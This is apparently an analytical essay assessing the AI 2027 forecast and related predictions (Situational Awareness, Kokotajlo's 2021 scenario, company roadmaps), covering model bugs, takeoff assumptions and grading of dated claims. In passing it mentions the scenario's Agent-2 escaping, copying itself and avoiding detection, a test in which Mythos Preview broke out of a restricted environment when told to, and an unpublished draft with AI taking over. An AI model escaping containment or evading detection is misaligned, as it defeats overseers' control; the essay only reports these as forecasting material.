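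A widely shared graph on the scenario's website also misrepresented the model. It seemed to show recent AI systems following the forecast, but the simulation had not produced it. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the code used 10%. The first version also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at twice its measured time horizon and left out the two oldest models METR had measured. Lifland compared the graph with simulated futures in which a Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, and agreed that the graph was not representative. AI Futures Project replaced it in December 2025 with a trajectory from the model.

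### The reply and the corrections

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist $500 for finding errors and promised to fix most of them. They conceded that the RE-Bench step might not be worth keeping, but maintained their main conclusion that a Superhuman Coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median forecast, then added that it might.

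The physicist also thought that people should avoid plans that depend on forecasts this uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that decisions about AI depend on some view of the future anyway, and they challenged critics to build a better model.

Lifland had already revised the model in May after other feedback. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second. Most of the change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement takes more research than the last. The revised model still contains accelerating curves, but the acceleration usually starts later and its rate varies.

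Another correction concerned the formula for how much AI speeds up research. The physicist had run the code's formula backwards and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in the formula. If research is 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the halfway value should be 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months earlier. The intended formula approaches 1 as it runs back in time, so it also removes the mismatch the physicist had found.

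These errors all made the forecast earlier or made it look better supported than it was, but they do not show that a Superhuman Coder was far away. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and no help from AI, the two thresholds still give dates from late 2028 to 2031. With METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, they give 2031 to 2034. Most of the spread comes from the doubling time and the required horizon, which the model takes as given. Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their project's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later.

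### FutureSearch's slower forecast

FutureSearch used the same list of gaps and got a median of 2032, four years after Lifland's and five after Jurkovic's. Its forecasters were more optimistic than either about reaching month-long projects, but they expected almost everything after that to take much longer.

The largest difference is over work without ready-made tests. On RE-Bench, agents can check their score at any time, and they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting a solution until the score rose, which is impossible without a defined score. FutureSearch also pointed out that engineers in a company have to follow the changing and often unstated wishes of dozens of colleagues, and that an AI would need a good memory to do this.

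For large codebases, FutureSearch thought an AI might need to understand a million lines to make a change safely, and that developers might struggle to generate suitable training data. It also allowed more time for AI to meet the final requirement of speed and low cost. If the first capable system costs about as much as a human engineer and works five times as fast, it still has to become 30 times cheaper and six times faster, a combined factor of 180. At a tenfold improvement each year, that would take about 27 months.

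FutureSearch then added roughly another year for events outside the model. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, a leading company might suffer a setback, and companies might not make automated coding their top priority. Only three forecasters contributed to the final figure, so it is better evidence of how sensitive the method is to judgement than of what forecasters in general believed.

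### From Superhuman Coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, assumes the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to reach it with a fixed supply of chips, then divide that time by how much AI speeds them up. The speed-up applies only to better algorithms and data, which they count as about half of AI progress.

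| Milestone | Date in the story | Model's median | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | March 2027 | – | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
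| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

In the last step, if the speed-up rises exponentially from 250-fold to 2,000-fold, AI does research that would take humans 95 years in about two months. The forecast is extremely uncertain, with an 80% range for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

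The speed-ups are mostly educated guesses. A Superhuman Coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but experiments still take time. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the likely benefits: 1.5 to 3 times from giving the most important project all the chips, 1.2 to 2 from smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from fewer wasted runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 from better experiments. They subtract a little because identical copies share blind spots. The result is a speed-up of 5.8 times, which they lower to 5.

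The same method gave an implausible 417 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead used two estimates from small surveys, 26 and 24. The figure of 250 depends on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the judgement of the company's best researcher instead of its typical one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI can go beyond the best human by two more jumps of this size, which multiplies the speed by about ten.

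Sceptics object that a shortage of chips would stop such a takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answers that better researchers get more out of the same chips, and that improved algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. The dispute depends partly on *r*, which is how many times the value of AI's research work doubles when the total research effort doubles. Without new chips, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

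The scenario's median figures imply an *r* of about 4. The researcher Tom Davidson had estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued it is probably near or below 1 because research needs data and experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's method misses some progress. It mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, but new algorithms can also do things the old ones could not do with any amount of compute. No one has measured that second kind of gain well, so the disagreement is unresolved.

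### Claims with dates

Unlike most scenarios, AI 2027 contains many claims specific enough to check.

| Date | Claim |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Mid-2025 | Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast |
| Mid-2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and starts to nationalise AI research |
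| 2026 | The leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion |
| End of 2026 | AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast |
| End of 2026 | AI uses 38 GW of power worldwide, 6 GW of it for the leading company |
| End of 2026 | The stock market has risen 30% in the year, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington |
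| February 2027 | China steals the weights of the leading company's best model |
| March 2027 | A company has a Superhuman Coder |
| July 2027 | The leading company announces AGI, and 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend |
| October 2027 | 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem |

The benchmark score, the revenue and the opinion polls are the easiest predictions to check. The research speed-up matters most to the scenario, because every later date depends on it, but outsiders can't observe it. Even a company's own staff would have to guess how fast they would have worked without AI.

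OpenBrain is also fictional, so a judge has to decide which real company to compare it with. If one company has the highest revenue and another the best model, the choice can change the grade.

The documents give different figures for some predictions. The main page puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion, while Dean's supplement puts it at $45 billion. The lower figure fits the $55 billion claim better, because a company whose revenue triples over a year ends it with annualized revenue about 1.6 times the year's total. Worldwide power use in 2026 is 38 GW on the main page and 29 GW in the supplement. A grader who used the supplement would reach a different verdict on both predictions, but neither gap is large enough to change the overall estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that actual progress is at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

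## How AI 2027's dated claims compare with events

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so its claims about 2025 and most of those about 2026 can now be checked. Its authors graded them in February 2026 and again in August, and several outsiders ran their own checks. Most found that events were following the scenario's general course, but more slowly. They disagree about how much more slowly, mainly because they count different claims.

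### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. If a score was predicted to rise from 40% to 60% in a year and only reached 50%, the multiplier is 0.5.

The February assessment averaged the multipliers within each category, such as compute, and then combined the categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on the method, which the assessment summarised as roughly 65%. Revenue and valuation shared a category that averaged 80%. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%.

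Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The authors prefer the category method because they are less uncertain about the supply of compute than about what a given amount of it can achieve. But under that method, one uncertain estimate in a small category can count as much as all seven compute predictions together.

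The authors put the pace at about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. These figures are not directly comparable with the 65%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. One of the dropped predictions was for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. Removing such a low result raises the average even if actual progress has not changed.

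### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, from about 21 months to about 32 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for the later estimates.

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
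| 70% | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

In February, the AI Futures Project also expected growth in training compute and the number of human researchers to slow. Adjusting its newer model for this moved the projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The August update applies the same method to the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It puts the milestone in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Those dates fit a scenario that reaches the milestone after about 20 months, around December 2026.

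The calculation applies one multiplier to the whole scenario, but from 2027 the scenario depends mainly on AI's own contribution to research, so an earlier delay need not carry over proportionally. If the acceleration depends on AI reaching a certain level of skill, reaching it slightly late could delay later events by much more than the calculation gives. Later events could also come sooner if AI reaches that level early, even though benchmark scores were behind.

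### The claims that have come due

| Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5%; above 85% by April 2026 |
| 65% on OSWorld | Mid-2025 | 61–70% by early October, on a revised test |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company has $18 billion in annualized revenue | Late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
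| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | Late 2025 | 0–2 months among top US companies |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast | Early 2026 | Behind, by the authors' February estimate |
| Best Chinese models are six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it by August |
| Leading company is secure against top criminal groups and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not met, in the authors' view |
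| Largest company has $38 billion in annualized revenue | September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Leading company has $55 billion in annualized revenue | End of 2026 | Passed by September |

AI 2027 also predicts that the stock market will rise 30% during 2026 and that 10,000 people will protest against AI in Washington by the end of December. It doesn't specify a stock index or who should count the crowd.

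### Benchmarks and task length

*AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, would rise from about 72% to 85% within a few months. The best score in summer 2025 was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, and the record at the end of the year was 80.9%. *Progress across reasoning, coding, science, and job displacement*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Models therefore passed 85% in the first months of 2026, at least four months later than predicted, even if "mid-2025" lasts until the end of August.

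*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review from October of that year, was more favorable, finding that the predictions had come true about a month late. It counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% on SWE-bench, a score obtained by running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. A commenter objected that such runs can cost more than paying a person, and that scores obtained this way had risen by only 1.8 points in four months. The commenter added that the forecast covered only four or five months, so being a month late meant progress was at least 20% slower than predicted.

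The prediction for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, is harder to grade because the test's maintainers released a revised version in July 2025, mainly to fix bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. The commenter first argued that the new test was easier and the prediction was therefore a clear miss, but withdrew the argument after seeing that some scores had fallen. On the new test, Sonnet 4.5 reached 61% at the end of September and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% a few days later, so by that measure the forecast was only slightly late.

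For coding tasks, the February grading compared METR's 80% time horizon with a typical path from the authors' April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as on that path, but 0.66 times as fast as on the erroneous graph on the scenario's website. The authors think their newer model would have given a figure between the two.

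That path gets much steeper, however, and reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview in May. To reach 120 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks, but METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a much longer 80% horizon, 26.7 hours on 1 September, but even that would have to double about every eight weeks. The prediction was on schedule in February, but it will therefore probably be far off by the end of the year.

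Naam also compares the scenario's path with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the path's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The forecast was about METR's tidier tasks, so this comparison does not test it directly. Lifland had set the required horizon at ten years of work partly because he expected such a gap. The gap suggests that a forecaster who sets a much lower threshold, such as Jurkovic's six weeks, is likely to expect automated coding too soon.

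### Revenue and valuation

The scenario's revenue forecast is its clearest success, although it was too low. Todd notes that the scenario predicted $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion. OpenAI's revenue, about $50 billion by a stricter way of counting partner sales, was also above the prediction.

The claim about revenue for the whole year is less clear, because the scenario's documents give different figures. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* uses the higher one, $45 billion, and traders gave it a 70% chance early in the year.

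OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion at publication to $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Lifland thought valuations had roughly caught up by spring 2026, when private trading put OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above the scenario's April figure of $1 trillion. The scenario's figure for the end of the year is $2.5 trillion.

Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. This is fair for revenue, since the superforecasters and survey respondents he compares it with were further off. But the scenario's predictions for 2027 depend on AI being able to do research, and fast-growing sales show only that customers find AI useful.

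### Why the uplift score was so low

In February, AI software research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the development of better algorithms, scored only 17%. One critic argued that the 65% average obscured this figure by combining it with those for data centres and benchmark scores, although uplift matters most to the forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% mostly reflects a change in their estimate of the starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high, and that its revised estimate for late 2025 was about what it originally assumed for the start of the year.

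A made-up example shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Suppose AI 2027 had assumed an uplift of 1.2 in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 for the following February, a gain of 0.3, and its authors later concluded that the true values were 1.0 and 1.25. The actual gain would be 0.05 measured from the original starting point, or 17% of the predicted gain, but 0.25 measured from the revised one, or 83%.

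The critic is still partly right. Uplift may have grown almost as fast as predicted, but its level was lower than in the scenario, and the level determines how much faster research goes. The estimates also rest on little data. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, but participants' own estimates in METR's trial had been badly wrong. Coding is also only part of research, so the tools speed up research as a whole by less.

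By August, public and internal uplift were being graded separately, and both were still well behind the other measures. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a new METR estimate to put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, the measure that had looked worst became the strongest argument for the scenario's dates, which shows how uncertain the 17% figure was.

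### Descriptions without numbers

AI 2027's authors judged most of its descriptions of 2025 correct. In the scenario, companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, fits this description well. The scenario also says coding agents are starting to transform programming. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code had over $500 million in annualized revenue. However, people gave agents orders through Slack or Teams less often than the scenario implies.

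Some of AI 2027's correct descriptions were easy to get right. Its account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario appeared, as the authors admit. Others are too vague to grade. The scenario has developers updating models "frequently" instead of finishing them. The authors counted this as correct because companies were releasing new versions more often, but one reader had taken it to mean retraining every day or week.

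The scenario also has no chatbot incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, however, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote limits the claim to behaviour that users did not encourage. Users had partly prompted Grok, so the authors left open whether the incident contradicted the claim.

They called the scenario's early 2026 chapter on coding automation "very on-point" and the next chapter, on China, more of a miss. They had seen no sign that China's leaders were merging the country's AI companies or giving them priority for chips. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, but had too little data to grade the scenario's claim about the leading Chinese company's share.

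AI 2027's largest error as of August concerned public attention. In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027, but the survey used to track this had shown no increase. The forecasters wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A commenter replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so the survey is the better guide. Another objection was that public attention has no bearing on how fast AI improves, so it should not count in estimates of the pace. That is a good reason to leave it out when calculating dates, but it remains a failed prediction about society.

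### Outside gradings and early warnings

An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's claims. In spring 2026 its creator rated them as follows:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 claims, which is 51% of the total, or 87% of the 31 that remain when the "emerging" and untestable claims are excluded. The percentage therefore depends more on which claims are counted than on any single rating. The tracker's creator concludes that most capabilities are behind schedule and that events in security and politics are early, but rates only four claims as behind. Many late capabilities must then be in other groups, such as "emerging".

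The main example of an event that came early is Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws. The tracker matches this ability to Agent-2, the scenario's model of January 2027, which would make it nine months early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches it to Agent-1, which is already good at hacking in late 2025, which would make Mythos a few months late. Unlike Agent-1, Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself and avoid detection. Mythos broke out of a restricted environment in a test after researchers told it to try, but FutureSearch does not think it had reached Agent-2's level.

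FutureSearch also sees parallels in the US government's dealings with AI companies. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with the leading company in late 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, more than a year earlier. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop some limits on the use of its models. A federal judge later blocked the order.

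FutureSearch compares this to the scenario's May 2027, when the leading company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety. The match is loose, because the scenario's targets are individuals inside a company that works closely with the government, whereas in reality the government acted against a whole company. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove safeguards. In the scenario, officials consider using the same law to take data centres from slower companies. Readers who look for parallels in such a detailed story will find some, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right. It moved its own median forecast for the arrival of a Superhuman Coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

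### How far the grades can be trusted

AI 2027's authors have an interest in a good grade, and they made several choices that affect it, including which predictions to drop and which company to compare with OpenBrain. There is little sign that these choices made their February grade too generous. They published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet, chose the averaging method that gave the lower result, and graded more harshly than *Checking in on AI-2027* did. The August grade is harder to compare with the February one because they changed the list of predictions.

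Benchmarks pose a different problem because developers revise or abandon them within a year or two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI is improving faster than the tests meant to measure it and that doubts about the tests' reliability are growing. Apart from time horizons, the benchmarks that AI 2027's authors now consider most important did not exist when they wrote the scenario, so it contains no predictions for them.

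Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are also weak evidence that the scenario will be right about 2027. Several readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* said that the early predictions were not radical and that even a sceptic might have made similar ones. One of them agreed with most of the scenario up to the end of 2026 and disagreed only from Agent-2 onward, when human researchers stop being essential. The readers knew of no slower scenario with numbers for the same benchmarks, which would have allowed a fairer comparison. In February, AI Futures Project expected that the evidence available by the end of 2026 would probably not show with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

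## Situational Awareness, earlier scenarios and company roadmaps

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario covering the years up to 2026. That scenario's accuracy is one reason readers took AI 2027 seriously. Other predictions for 2026 and 2027 come from a former OpenAI employee, AI companies and writers who expect slow progress.

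### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) covers 2022 to 2026 one year at a time, the method he later used for AI 2027. The story gives dates and numbers but no probabilities.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies train language models to be chatbots, which are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B |
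| 2024 | The hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Neither happened |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | US controls began in 2022 |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero did roughly this in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers improve results by letting models run longer before they answer | OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 |
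| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Assistants arrived, and more people use chatbots than he expected |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | No large effect so far |

The story's passages on reasoning are the most impressive. In its 2024, models write notes as they work through a problem, but the notes drift off topic and into gibberish. In its 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger than on running them longer in "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for systems in which several model calls plan, do and check parts of a task. Today's reasoning models and agents work much like this. Kokotajlo told the journalist Clara Collier that he had simply asked at each stage what the obvious next step was, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

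Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. In the story, AI-driven censorship and persuasion have split the internet by 2026 into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Religious conservatives have their own email, social network and payment system. In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo concedes that he basically missed this. He had expected technology companies to keep using moderation to favour the left, and conservatives to respond by building their own services. Instead, many companies stopped, and some changed sides. He still thinks AI propaganda could be having a large hidden effect, because the people who run such campaigns don't publish their results. A hidden effect would not make the prediction correct, though, because separate email and payment systems would be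 easy to see.

Kokotajlo also concedes that he expected new chip factories too soon and was wrong about how developers would train agents. He thought they would train language models on large numbers of games, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. The assistants in his story play video games with their users, but he had not worked out that processing video would be expensive and bring in little money.

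Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing some exceptions. A claim-by-claim check, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), is less favorable, rating 19 of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share rated fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so individual verdicts are debatable. They still found technical claims more accurate than social ones, which fits what Kokotajlo has conceded.

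In a later comment on the post, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft for 2027, which he never published, had AI taking over from people, with runaway technological change somewhere between 2027 and 2029. He worried that readers who thought such things were decades away had found the chapters up to 2026 reasonable without noticing where they led. The published chapters are good evidence that he can predict the next technical step, but they end before the runaway change, so they don't test his prediction of it. He told Collier that AI 2027 should be harder to get right, because it covers more technological changes in less time.

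### Counting orders of magnitude

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) was the best-known argument for AGI by 2027 before AI 2027 appeared. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published the 165-page series in June 2024. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Later in the same chapter, he makes the stronger claim that the world is on course for AGI by then. He does not give a probability for either claim.

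He counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2-fold. He estimates that better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in effective compute, so their orders of magnitude add.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
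|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

*Situational Awareness* gives a best guess of five orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute by the end of 2027, slightly more than the trends behind it imply. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each add half an order of magnitude a year, which gives only four over the four years it describes. To reach five, training compute has to grow a thousandfold, or the count has to cover the full 57 months from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the projected growth of 100 to 1,000 times in training compute alone implies a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end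 of 2027. Epoch AI's trend gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2027, near the bottom of that range.

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, people preferred a small model trained on human feedback to one over 100 times larger without it. Letting models reason step by step was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems. On a set of METR's agent tasks, the same base model's success rate rose from 5% to 20% with further training, and to nearly 40% with better training, tools and software. He doesn't add these gains to the total because they are hard to convert into compute, but he thinks they are of a similar size.

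He expected the next such gain to come from longer thinking. At about 100 words a minute, the few hundred tokens a chatbot could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens to several months. In the board game Hex, about 16 times as much computing during play could replace a roughly tenfold increase in training. If language models behaved the same way, 10,000 times as much thinking would be worth about 1,000 times as much training. He suggested a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which uses reinforcement learning for this purpose.

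The weakest step in the argument is from effective compute to AGI. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then argues that another jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert. No measurement shows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute a model needs to do a given human job. A model could gain five and still lack something a researcher needs, such as the ability to learn from months of work on one project. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the uncertainty is large and that progress could stall if developers run out of training data.

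### Clusters and revenue against the forecast

The series also forecasts the size of the largest training cluster.

| Year | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion |

After one year, the forecast looked too fast. An audit in June 2025 found that the largest confirmed training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while the trend implied about 300,000. At 3.2-fold annual growth, that shortfall is a delay of roughly seven to eleven months. But by November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed a gigawatt of computing equipment, so the forecast's power figure for 2026 was right. It is unknown whether any company has used a whole gigawatt site for one training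 run.

The forecast for 2028 requires another tenfold increase in electrical power in two years. Computing capacity at the largest site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would be enough if chips' energy efficiency stayed the same. Chips are becoming more efficient, so the same growth would bring the site to perhaps 7 or 8 GW.

The audit also judged that progress in algorithms and unhobbling roughly matched Aschenbrenner's pace. This only weakly supports his forecast, because the audit's estimate for algorithms ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year (1.6-fold to 6.3-fold), so progress could have been much slower or faster than he expected. Some of the estimated gain came from new training methods whose inventors reported large savings, and one reader objected that few such methods are ever used in large training runs.

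Revenue has been the most disputed part of the record. Aschenbrenner supposed that a big technology company might have $10 billion in annualized AI revenue in early 2025 and, if this doubled every six months, $100 billion by mid-2026. The $10 billion figure was about right, since Microsoft reported $13 billion in January 2025. The mid-2026 date for $100 billion was a little early even on his own assumptions, because a tenfold rise at that pace takes 20 months and would end around September 2026.

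Aschenbrenner's $100 billion revenue forecast was for a single company, and he named Google, Microsoft and Meta as examples. It would have been accurate for the AI industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, but Anthropic alone had around $65 billion in September. An evaluation in March 2026 called revenue his clearest miss, and a commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not bad for a two-year forecast. His investment forecasts were closer. He expected about $500 billion worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and a two-year scorecard found spending ahead of his projections.

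### Did open models fade?

The same scorecard, from June 2026, rated eight of Aschenbrenner's claims: three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as wrong. The open claims are AGI by 2027 and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The claim rated wrong is, in the scorecard's wording, that "open source fades" while secret algorithms give the US a durable lead. Chinese models that anyone can download were then three to six months behind the best closed models.

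The scorecard's creator says that Anthropic's Claude helped substantially with the research and drafting. This verdict depends on paraphrasing Aschenbrenner as predicting that open models would fade. In his chapter on scaling, he instead argues that companies had stopped publishing their best methods, so their approaches would diverge and open source would "have a much harder time competing". Open models did stay behind, so the sentence is correct if read narrowly. The underlying expectation did badly, because a gap of a few months is small for developers who supposedly lacked the key methods.

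The creator defended the harsher grade by pointing to the series' policy advice. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their algorithms and model weights like military secrets. The creator argued that if rivals can release something nearly as good within months, perhaps partly by training on the closed model's answers, secrecy only delays them. One reader replied that investors would not put so much money into closed models if open ones were close substitutes.

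A lead matters more when progress is faster. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. At that pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of ordinary research. The small gap in 2026 is therefore evidence against a lasting American advantage at the ordinary pace of progress, but it doesn't refute his argument about a takeoff.

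### What companies said would happen

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as a system that can match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use any interface available to a person working at a computer, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

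By early December 2026, AI had a strong claim to meeting the first part of Anthropic's definition in mathematics. Todd reports that in September it solved the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Models could also finish week-long tasks when a program could check the answers. Meeting the definition in "most fields" is much harder, though, and models still did much worse on work that needs judgement. The period Anthropic predicted has not ended, but meeting the whole definition by early 2027 would take a large improvement in a few months. Kokotajlo told Collier that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been too optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive.

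OpenAI's goals are narrower. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals. They were internal targets, whereas Anthropic's date was a forecast that could prove wrong.

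Altman announced no test for either goal. If an intern is someone who can carry out a well-defined, week-long experiment, METR's results suggest that the best models had roughly reached that level by autumn 2026. If an intern should also notice when an experiment is badly designed, the evidence that models had reached that level is much weaker. A useful target would have specified a set of research problems and the share that the system had to finish without help.

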